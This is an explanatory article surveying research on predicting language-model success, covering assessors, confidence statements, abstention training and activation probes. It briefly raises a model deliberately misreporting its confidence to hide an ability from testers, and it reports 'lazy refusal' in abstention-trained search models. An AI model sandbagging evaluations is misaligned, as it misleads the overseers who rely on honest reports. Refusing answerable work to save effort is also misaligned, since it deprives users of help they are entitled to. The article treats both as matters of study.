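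Training usually minimises the log loss, which is −ln p when the model succeeds and −ln(1 − p) when it fails, where p is the assessor's predicted probability of success. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 if the model succeeds and 2.3 if it fails. If the model succeeds on 80% of prompts with the same features, the average loss is lowest when the assessor predicts 0.8 for all of them. Assessors therefore tend to be well calibrated on prompts like those in their training data.

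### From word counts to whole sentences

Length, word rarity and sentence structure take little compute to measure, and a person can see which of them lowered a prediction. Text embeddings capture a prompt's topic better but are harder to interpret. A fine-tuned language model processes the entire prompt, so it can in principle distinguish "which of these is a prime number" from "which of these is not".

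An assessor can also look up results on similar past prompts. If the model succeeded on four of the five nearest ones, the estimated chance of success is 80%. This requires no training, but it assumes that prompts with similar wording are about equally hard. "What is 17 × 23?" and "What is 48,317 × 90,523?" are worded almost identically, yet a small model without a calculator is much more likely to get the first right.

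### Carrying search methods over to prompts

*VAP3*, from Toronto Metropolitan University, is the closest test of what the 2024 workshop called prompt performance prediction. It uses 8,028 original questions for training and 3,441 for testing, drawn from TriviaQA and from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. Llama 3.1 wrote about nine rewordings of each question and answered every version. A version counts as a success if its answer matches the reference.

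The predictor is based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. It reads the original question q alongside one rewording v, outputs a probability f(q, v), and repeats this for each of the n rewordings. The estimate is the average:

estimate(q) = (1/n) · Σ f(q, vᵢ)

The researchers also trained the predictor on altered copies of the questions, so that trivial changes such as typos would not sway it. They slightly shifted the numbers that represent each word, in the direction that most increased the predictor's error, and kept the original label.

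They compared this method with several adapted from search. One resembles the clarity score, but it has no document collection to compare against, so it measures how far a question's wording diverges from that of its rewordings. It was right 55% of the time on TriviaQA and 52% on HotpotQA. The other untrained methods scored between 42% and 57%, and random guessing scored 50%. VAP3 did better, with 69.3% and 73.0%, and so did BERTPE, a trained predictor from search that reads one question at a time.

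These accuracies look weaker beside a predictor that always gives the more common outcome. The share of successes follows from each method's published accuracy, precision and recall:

| | Accuracy | Implied share of successes | Accuracy of always giving the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTPE, TriviaQA | 64.8% | 46% | 54% |
| VAP3, TriviaQA | 69.3% | 67% | 67% |
| BERTPE, HotpotQA | 71.0% | 11% | 89% |
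| VAP3, HotpotQA | 73.0% | 23% | 77% |

On HotpotQA, predicting failure every time would have been more accurate than either method. The implied shares also differ between the two methods on the same dataset, so the methods may have been scored on different sets of prompts, which makes VAP3's lead over BERTPE uncertain. A predictor can still rank prompts usefully when its accuracy is below this baseline, but the paper reports no AUROC to measure this. The method also needs a language model to write nine rewordings of each new prompt, which takes extra compute.

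### What one model's record says about another

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to predict whether a named model would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The predictor reads the model's name and the question, and the probability it assigns to the word "yes" is its estimate of the chance of a correct answer. They used about 10,000 questions per model for training and 3,500 for testing.

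They varied how much the predictor could see, and whether it trained on one model's record or on the records of eight models. For predictions about Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was:

| What the predictor sees | One model's record | Eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

Only the first row shows predictions made before the model answers. The chosen option helps because the predictor can check it against its own knowledge, and the full response adds clues such as hesitant phrasing.

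Other models' records helped even when the predictor saw only the question, which suggests that models tend to fail on the same questions. In ten MMLU subjects, the eight models' accuracies had a standard deviation of less than 5 percentage points. But the predictor with eight models' records also trained on eight times as many examples. When Xiao and colleagues trained both predictors until they stopped improving, the gap between the versions that saw full responses shrank from 0.033 to 0.018. Longer training may therefore explain some of the question-only gain too.

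A model had no clear advantage in predicting its own success. From the question alone, Qwen2.5-72B predicted its own results with an AUROC of 0.763 and Llama-3-70B's with 0.753. Llama-3-70B predicted its own results with 0.747 and Qwen's with 0.732, so Qwen predicted Llama's results slightly better than Llama did. These differences are small, and the same experiment with a smaller model gave 0.719 in one run and 0.730 in another. Probes, which use a model's internal activations, test more directly whether a model has information about its own success that other models lack.

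The accuracy in this experiment is less impressive than the AUROC. The two predictors correctly predicted whether Llama-3-70B would answer correctly 77.6% and 78.2% of the time, but that model answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done as well. The scores help identify riskier questions, but few questions were risky enough for a confident prediction of failure.

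The predictor trained on eight records also worked for models that were not in its training data. For Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on that model's own record. However, the predictor was given the full response in this test, so it could succeed by checking the answer, even with no information about Phi-3-mini's abilities. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well it would predict success from the question alone.

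A short test of a new model can also help predict where it will succeed. In *100 Instances Is All You Need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) ran each new model on a small set of reference questions, then gave an assessor those results and the features of the new question. The assessor had already learned from other models how results on the reference set relate to results on other questions. On familiar kinds of question, it predicted about as well as assessors trained on all of the new model's results, and choosing reference questions at random worked as well as some more elaborate selection methods. On unfamiliar kinds, predictions were worse and no method was clearly best.

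### How much the wording matters

If wording affects success, a program might pick the better of two prompts without running either. In *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) tested this on one task, sorting software requirements into functional ones (what the software does) and non-functional ones (such as how fast it must respond). They started with 100 pairs of definitions of the two categories. A language model reworded each pair to lower, preserve or raise each of 30 linguistic measures, which made 9,000 variants. The rest of the prompt stayed the same.

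Five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then sorted 625 requirements with each variant. A random forest used 124 linguistic features to predict the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. It explained about 42% of the variance in that score (R² = 0.418), with a typical error of 0.057. These two figures imply that always predicting the average would have given a typical error of about 0.075, so the random forest reduced the error by roughly a quarter.

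Grammatical relations between words were nearly enough on their own to predict scores, with an R² of 0.375. Word and sentence length alone explained almost nothing, and the same was true of vocabulary variety. The most informative feature was the share of noun compounds, such as "system quality requirements". A higher share went with lower scores. Motger and colleagues suggest unpacking such phrases, for example into "requirements about system quality". The features ranked similarly for all five models.

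The R² may overstate how well this would work on a new prompt. The researchers balanced the training and test sets by type of rewording but did not keep the 90 variants of each original pair together. A forest could therefore have learned to recognise a pair of definitions that worked badly and then been tested on close copies of it. Also, when the language model reworded text to lower a measure, it succeeded for only 46% of the measures, partly because some were already near zero.

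The study predicts how well a set of instructions works on average over 625 requirements. It can't show which of those requirements a model will misclassify, because the instructions are the same for all of them.

### A few test cases and a prior

Developers often reuse one set of instructions on many inputs, for example to decide whether each string in a file is a valid phone number. In *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) call the instructions, together with the model and settings used to run them, a prompt program. They study how to predict such a program's performance on future inputs from whether it passed or failed a few tests.

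Predicting whether a prompt will succeed depends on the prior, which is how often programs of that kind succeed. Zheng and colleagues had language models write 700 ordinary programs and 700 prompt programs for 70 tasks, and ran each on about 100 inputs. Nearly all the ordinary programs were either entirely right or entirely wrong, while many of the prompt programs were almost right.

That difference changes what a passed test means. Suppose half of all programs always work and half never do. A single pass then proves that a program always works. If instead half always work and half succeed on 80% of inputs, a program of the second kind passes three tests 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. After three passes, there is still about a one in three chance that the program fails on a fifth of inputs.

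For a prior that covers every possible success rate, they use the Beta distribution. Beta(α, β) has a mean of α / (α + β), and updating it takes only addition. After a passes and b failures it becomes

Beta(α + a, β + b), with mean (α + a) / (α + β + a + b)

Beta(1, 1) treats all success rates as equally likely. If a similar program has passed 15 of 20 tests, its record turns this into Beta(16, 6), which can serve as the prior for the new program:

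| Prior | Estimate before testing | After three passes | After three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Beta(16, 6) | 73% | 76% | 64% |

With the informed prior, a short run of luck has much less effect. But if the similar program isn't similar enough, its 20 tests are misleading.

The RAP method finds past tasks whose text resembles the new test cases. It then picks the five past prompt programs whose passes and failures on those tasks best match the new program's, and averages the five resulting Beta distributions. RAP weights the five equally, whereas a full Bayesian update would give more weight to the programs that better predicted the new results. However, RAP does weaken the prior from any program whose past results conflict with the new ones. It also limits each prior to the influence of about 40 tests, so enough real tests will always outweigh it.

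The experiments covered 60 prompt programs for exam questions, coding and simulated household tasks, run on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. RAP's estimates were closer to the true success rates than those from the uniform prior or a prior built on the whole collection. This held even when the collection contained no tasks from the new domain, though including some improved the estimates. The advantage was smaller for GPT-5-mini, whose programs were more often entirely right or entirely wrong. If that trend continues, a few passed tests will be stronger evidence that a prompt program works when it runs on a stronger model.

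### When the system retrieves documents

For a system with retrieval, success depends on the question, the model and the documents the search returns. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave Llama-3-8B the top two documents from each of three search methods. Its average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 0.33 with the standard method, BM25, and 0.48 with the best of the three. The model's weights did not change, so better search alone can bring many questions inside the domain of competence.

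Retrieval can also move a question out of the model's domain of competence. Without any documents, the model correctly answered that Kareem Abdul-Jabbar has won the most NBA MVP awards. It got the question wrong when given a passage that described the player with the record six awards but never named him.

Tian and colleagues define the benefit of retrieval as

benefit = score with documents − score without documents

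and predict both this benefit and the quality of the final answer. Their predictors combine search-based measures, the readability of the documents, and how surprising the model finds the retrieved text given the question. Before the model answered, the best combinations had rank correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 with answer quality and 0.22 to 0.24 with the benefit. Adding the model's confidence in its finished answer raised the first range to 0.37 to 0.40 but the second only to about 0.26. Benefit is harder to predict because it also depends on what the model would have answered without help.

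Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, got higher correlations by training a language model on 24,000 questions and their retrieved passages. Its predictions had a correlation of up to 0.50 with the benefit of retrieval, but only 0.12 in the worst of 36 settings. A version that also read the answers produced with and without retrieval reached 0.45 to 0.89. Statistics based on the question's words, such as their rarity, mostly had correlations between 0 and 0.1. The researchers didn't train a language model on the questions alone, so their results show only that simple word statistics predict the benefit poorly.

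The correlations in the two papers aren't directly comparable. Dado and colleagues measure benefit as the logarithm of a ratio, so a rise in quality from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as one from 0.4 to 0.8. Tian and colleagues use the difference, so the second rise counts four times as much as the first.

In one of Dado and colleagues' settings, retrieval made answers worse for over 30% of HotpotQA questions, although most gains and losses were close to zero. Retrieving only when they predicted it would help gave better answers than always retrieving.

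Some newer systems search repeatedly, reading the results and writing a new query each time. In *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald made such systems answer after every search and found that answer quality often stopped improving well before the system finished. Trained predictors estimated the quality at each step with a correlation above 0.43. Using these predictions to stop early cut about 11% of the steps and kept about 98% of the final quality. The predictions come partway through the work, so they can eliminate later steps but can't prevent a hopeless attempt from starting.

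### Forecasts from a description, and forecasts by people

A tester may want to know how a model will do on a benchmark that doesn't exist yet. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) built EvalCast, a collection of 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, each with a description of the task and test conditions. The descriptions leave out the name of the test dataset and all results.

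GPT-5's forecasts from these descriptions were off by an average of 14.7 points out of 100 for results from 2023 and 2024, and by 14.8 for results from 2025. Always guessing the average score would have been off by 21.4 and 23.0 points. Averaging the scores of the most similar descriptions gave errors of 19.9 and 21.2. GPT-5 did about as well on 79 results that it forecast just after their publication, so it probably wasn't mainly recalling scores.

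With an error of nearly 15 points, the forecasts were too inaccurate for deciding whether a model is fit for a job, but they were more useful for ranking tasks by difficulty. When two parts of one benchmark differed only in their content, GPT-5 picked the harder part much more often than chance.

Park and colleagues also examined the 100 largest errors in forecasts of accuracy. In about a third, GPT-5's forecast was too close to the score expected from random guessing. In another third, it underestimated how mistakes accumulate over several steps. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time at each of five steps gets all five right only 59% of the time if the errors are independent.

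People make forecasts like these whenever they decide what to ask a model. In an early online quiz, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked visitors how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of a series of problems. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. They found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because a correct answer to a hard question led people to trust the model on others that it couldn't handle.

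In a newer, small comparison, Park and colleagues asked seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning to forecast 20 scores each from the EvalCast descriptions. The students were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average, and GPT-5 did better on the same items. The students forecast scores for whole benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how well people predict success on single prompts.

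### Learning the topic instead of the difficulty

An assessor can score well by learning which topics the model does badly on, without learning why. Suppose the test set has 1,000 chemistry questions, of which the model answers 40% correctly, and 1,000 history questions, of which it answers 90% correctly. An assessor that recognises only the subject predicts a 0.4 chance of success on every chemistry question and 0.9 on every history question. It is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.77, about as high as the question-only results on MMLU.

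Now suppose a new benchmark has easy chemistry and hard history, so the success rates are reversed. The same assessor's AUROC falls to 0.23, far worse than guessing. This is an extreme version of what probably happened to Zhou and colleagues' word embeddings on new benchmarks. Their fine-tuned language model's performance dropped less, so it had probably learned something besides the topic.

Text similarity is also a poor guide to whether two subjects are similarly difficult. Zheng and colleagues found that chemistry and engineering questions are close in wording, but that the success rates of prompt programs on them are distributed quite differently. An assessor trained only on engineering questions could therefore make confident but wrong predictions about chemistry.

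Measuring AUROC within each subject would expose the problem. In the chemistry and history example, it would be 0.5 for both, because the assessor gives every question in a subject the same score. Testing on subjects or benchmarks left out of training is stricter, and PredictaBoard, a benchmark for assessors, includes unfamiliar data for this reason. The question-only tests by Xiao and colleagues used training and test questions from the same 57 subjects, so part of their AUROC may come from recognising subjects.

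Recalibration uses a few results from the new data to make the scores more accurate, but it keeps their order, so it solves only part of the problem. When Xiao and colleagues moved a predictor with access to the responses from MMLU to TriviaQA, its average calibration error was 0.105. Recalibrating it on 5% of the new dataset cut the error to 0.031 and left the AUROC at 0.896. This worked because the scores were already in a good order. If an assessor ranks history above chemistry but the model is actually better at chemistry, this kind of recalibration can at best give both subjects the same score.

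Training data that covers each subject at several levels of difficulty would help more, because the topic would no longer predict the outcome. For a subject that has already changed, a few direct tests can show that the old estimate is wrong. If the model answers nine of ten new chemistry questions correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy is 60% to 98%, which excludes the old estimate of 40%.

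## Asking the model whether it will succeed

A user can add a line to the prompt such as "How likely are you to solve this, from 0 to 100%?", and the model writes a number, called its stated confidence, before it attempts the task. This method requires no graded answers, whereas an assessor needs thousands before it can predict anything. It works with any model that accepts text, including those whose weights and training data are secret.

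### Judging an answer and predicting one

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied two kinds of self-assessment in Anthropic's language models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. In the first, the model answers a question and then judges whether its answer is "True" or "False", and the probability it assigns to "True" is called P(True). Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them improved its judgments on short-answer tasks. P(True) can be computed only after the model has answered, so it can't be used to decide in advance whether a prompt is worth trying.

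The second kind, P(IK), is the probability that the model knows the answer ("I know"), estimated from the question alone. The researchers first had the model write this probability as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains on unfamiliar tasks. They then sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and fine-tuned the model, with an extra output, to predict the share that were correct. P(IK) is therefore learned from a record of successes and failures, as an assessor's predictions are.

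The AUROC of P(IK) for the largest model depended heavily on which tasks it had trained on:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

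The school mathematics problems were new to both versions. On unfamiliar tasks, the probabilities were mostly too low, even where the ranking was good. The clearest example is arithmetic, where the version trained only on trivia ranked problems well but had a Brier score (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) of 0.194. Training on arithmetic reduced the score to 0.042.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had never trained the model to estimate P(IK) on prompts with articles.

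P(IK) may reflect how hard a question is for models in general, rather than what one particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different data, using trivia questions that only one of the two could answer. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only it could answer and 41% on those only the second could answer. The second model's averages were 48% on its own questions and 41% on the first's. These gaps of 5 and 7 points are small, which fits Xiao and colleagues' later finding that models had no clear advantage in predicting their own results.

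### Forecasts for 1,140 coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025) tested stated confidence without any special training. Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They switched reasoning off so that no model could solve a task before predicting its success. The results therefore don't cover models with reasoning on, a setting people often use for difficult work.

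Every model overestimated its success rate. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most models did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. The Claude models also improved at this, though most still did worse than several Llama and GPT models.

Overconfidence and poor discrimination are separate faults. Suppose a model's true success rates on four prompts are 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, but it predicts 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. It is badly calibrated, and a user who trusts the 90% estimate will see three times as many failures as expected. But it ranks the prompts in the correct order, and subtracting 20 points corrects every estimate.

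Extreme overconfidence can also damage the ranking. Stated confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model that overestimates its success rate by 20 points gives the same 100% to prompts it gets right 80% of the time and prompts it gets right 90% of the time.

### Accepting or declining work

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine coding contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. It could see its earlier contracts and their outcomes when it considered the next one. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, which gives

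expected profit per contract = 0.5 · (share of solvable tasks accepted) − 0.5 · (share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepts every task earns nothing on average, and one that accepts all the solvable tasks and no others earns 50 cents. A model that accepts 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the others earns 15 cents.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits had risen. It had not become better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, but declining more offers let it use the ability it already had, which an overconfident model that accepts nearly everything does not use. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made about zero profit. Over 512 series of contracts, all the models still predicted success more than half the time on average, even though they had failed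 half the tasks.

The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, though somewhat cautious. Their bad decisions therefore came mainly from bad estimates, so correcting the estimates should improve the decisions.

### Tasks with many steps

The third experiment tested whether models' forecasts improve as they work on a task. It used 499 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, which require a model to read and change existing code. Ten models, four of them with reasoning switched on, estimated their chances of success after every action. Only GPT-4o, the weakest at the tasks, became much less overconfident as it worked, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve. But their confidence on the other tasks slowly rose too,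 and by the later steps their discrimination was worse than at the start. The reasoning models did no better than the rest.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models on 100 harder software tasks, each taking up to about 15 minutes. A separate copy of the model made each prediction. Before the attempt, it could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it could also see the proposed solution.

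| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The predictions made with less information ranked the tasks slightly better for all three models. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, and even Claude's 0.64 has an interval of 0.49 to 0.78, which includes the score expected from guessing. A task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser shows how a finished solution might mislead a reviewer. Beforehand, the copy gave a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on knowing the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a plausible solution, it gave 82%, but the solution failed.

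Asking several models would not have helped much. In 87% of cases, all three agreed before the attempt on whether the task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the predictions for good and bad solutions equally. Rescaling the original predictions worked better, cutting the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, though the AUROC stayed at 0.58. The rescaled predictions are therefore accurate on average but seldom identify a task that is safe to delegate.

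Smaller models tend to be worse calibrated. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares models' forecasts with their results on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

A model's stated confidence can also have a high AUROC but be a poor guide to whether the current attempt will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) examines small Qwen models on simulated household tasks. In two sets of results, their stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.74 for comparisons between different tasks, but only 0.65 in both sets for comparisons between attempts at the same task. The number of steps taken so far, used alone, had higher AUROCs for comparisons between attempts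 at the same task (0.75 and 0.68).

The leading models in these tests are now about a year old, and the improvement among Claude models may have continued. But Opus 4.5 still overestimated its success by 34 points after reviewing its solutions.

### Why models misstate their chances

A model generates a stated probability of success the same way it generates any other text. Pre-training teaches it how people express confidence, but the pre-training data can't include the model's own success rate, because the model didn't exist when the data was collected. Unless later training gives the model feedback on its own performance, the number probably reflects how people usually talk about such tasks more than how well the model does them.

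Some models also give similar forecasts for most tasks, which helps little in telling easy tasks from hard ones. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before the attempt averaged 99%. In one test in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, with random sampling turned off, the smaller Qwen model gave 50% before its first step on every task.

Training after pre-training can also distort a model's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that their pre-trained models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the options in multiple-choice questions. Models further trained on human preferences looked miscalibrated, but a single adjustment to how strongly the probabilities favoured the top option mostly fixed this. These probabilities come from the model's output layer, so they can be accurate even when the percentage the model writes to state its confidence is not.

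The wording of a model's answer is no more dependable than a numerical confidence it states. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) gave five open-weight models questions that lacked a necessary detail. The models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. They were less accurate than on the complete questions but expressed no more uncertainty. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that most models gave lower confidence for hallucinated answers than for correct ones, but that their confidence in hallucinated answers was often still high. For one DeepSeek setting, average confidence was almost the same for hallucinated and correct answers.

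A model could also misreport deliberately, for instance to hide an ability from testers. Barkan and colleagues found that a model's stated probabilities strongly predicted which contracts it accepted, which suggests that the models were acting on those probabilities. This result doesn't rule out misreporting in a setting where a model would gain from it.

### Does grading reward guessing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, partly blame benchmarks for hallucination. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing gives the best expected score however unsure the model is. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade this way, and the tenth may score "I don't know" below a reply that contains errors.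 Developers use benchmark scores to choose between training methods, so they may end up selecting models that guess.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is q, then

expected score for answering = q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. AA-Omniscience, whose index deducts a point for each error, in effect sets a target of 50% without stating it in the question.

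A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 with an experiment on 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% and correct ones from 49% to 42%. The change made the model worse by accuracy alone, but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error lost a point. The other three models showed the same pattern.

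The paper also compares two smaller OpenAI models, first on the plain questions and then with an instruction always to give a best guess:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

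On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both are instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. The instruction made GPT-5-mini answer about an additional 62% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 6 percentage points, so roughly one in ten of the extra guesses was right. Of the answers it gave without the instruction, 43% were right. Its decisions to abstain therefore helped predict whether it would answer correctly, but accuracy does not measure this.

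These results show that accuracy scores penalise caution, but not that benchmarks caused models to guess. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the plain questions and o4-mini only 3%, though both come from the same company and are ranked on the same leaderboards. Developers can evidently train cautious models under the current scoring system.

Stating the penalty doesn't make current models cautious enough. The four leading models abstained more often as the stated penalty for errors rose, but when it was the equivalent of 3 or 9 points, all of them scored below the zero they would have got by refusing every question. The *Nature* paper also concedes that real users rarely state a confidence target, so a test without one is closer to normal use.

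### Training models to abstain

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This allows a more direct test of the incentive to guess, because developers can give 1 point for a correct answer, give 0 for abstaining and deduct points for an error. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining and finds that it controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucinations. This supports Kalai and colleagues' claim that models guess less when the scoring rewards guessing less.

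However, a model trained with a fixed penalty learns only one level of caution, so users who tolerate different amounts of error would need separately trained models. An earlier attempt trained one model to follow whatever target the prompt states, but the model behaved the same at every target. Some researchers concluded that a single model lacks the capacity to learn them all.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) finds a simpler explanation in the arithmetic of the training method. The method samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers are right and four are wrong. With a target of 50%, the rewards are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the adjusted rewards are +1 and −1. With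 a target of 90%, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5. The adjusted rewards are again +1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. It has an effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

They therefore left out the division. This restored the difference between targets but let the huge penalties at high targets dominate training, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards at those targets. The scaling doesn't change when answering is the better choice, because it multiplies every reward at a given target by the same positive number.

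With this method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to follow the target. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy is still well short of the 90% target, so a user can't treat the target as a guarantee.

The extra caution also costs useful answers. Treating the averages as if they came from one set of 100 questions gives:

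| Target | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 26 | 19 |
| 90% | 41 | 10 | 49 |

The higher target prevents 16 wrong answers but loses 14 correct ones, which may be worthwhile for medical questions but not for a pub quiz.

Developers can instead train a model to state a probability and let the user decide what to do with it. If the reward subtracts the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), the model does best on average by stating its true chance of success. He and colleagues compared their method with RLCR, a 2025 method that trains models to report their confidence. The two were about equally well calibrated with the 4-billion-parameter model, and theirs did better overall with a 30-billion-parameter one. Users need a separate rule to turn a stated probability into a decision, but users with different standards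 can use the same probability.

Neither approach necessarily avoids the compute needed for an attempt. A model trained to abstain may work through most of a problem before it declines, which protects the user from a wrong answer but still uses much of that compute.

Rewarding abstention can also produce a model that gives up too easily. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes this "lazy refusal" in models that search for information, where refusing takes far less work than a long search. Its method first measures how often the model solves each training question when it cannot refuse. Refusing a question that the model usually solves then earns little reward, while refusing one that it almost never solves earns nearly as much as a correct answer. If the model refuses too many questions overall, the reward for refusing falls and can become a penalty.

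When a prompt lacks necessary information that the user can supply, a model should identify what is missing as well as abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter model trained on such questions, with a reward that depends on both declining to answer and correctly identifying the missing detail. On unanswerable questions it performed comparably to much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, and it still did well on answerable ones. This skill differs from recognising a gap in its own knowledge, because no model could answer a question with a missing detail, however much it knew.

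## Reading the prediction from the model's internal activations

Even when a model's stated confidence is too high, its internal computation may contain a better estimate of its chance of answering correctly. When a language model processes a prompt, it turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and every layer updates that list using the lists for earlier tokens. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers, each producing 2,560 numbers per token. The list for the last token of the prompt is usually the most useful for prediction, because it can combine information from the whole prompt and the model computes its first output token from it.

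A probe is a small classifier that estimates from the model's activations whether its answer will be correct. To train one, a tester runs the model on a set of questions, saves the activations at the end of each prompt, then lets the model answer and grades the answers. For a new prompt, the probe needs only the activations that the model already computes when it processes the prompt, before it writes anything. A probe works much like an assessor, except that its features come from inside the model instead of from the text.

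### A direction from failure to success

One of the simplest probes compares two averages. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took the activations at one layer and averaged them over the questions the model got right (μ₊) and over those it got wrong (μ₋). The difference between the averages is a direction, w, and the point halfway between them is μ:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

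μ = (μ₊ + μ₋) / 2

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / |w|

Here h is the activation for a new prompt and |w| is the length of w. The dot means multiply the matching numbers and add the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 5) for successes and (1, 1) for failures. Then w is (3, 4), which has length 5, and μ is (2.5, 3). A prompt with h = (4, 4) differs from μ by (1.5, 1), so its score is (1.5 · 3 + 1 · 4) / 5, or 1.7. A prompt with h = (2, 2) scores −1.1. A positive score means that the prompt's activation is closer to the average for successes than to the average for failures.

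AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so they don't need to be probabilities. To convert them to probabilities, a tester can fit an S-shaped curve to the scores and outcomes of additional graded questions. A more flexible classifier might predict better, but the researchers chose this one to test whether a single direction in the activations separates questions the model will answer correctly from those it will get wrong.

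### From trivia to cities, birth years and medals

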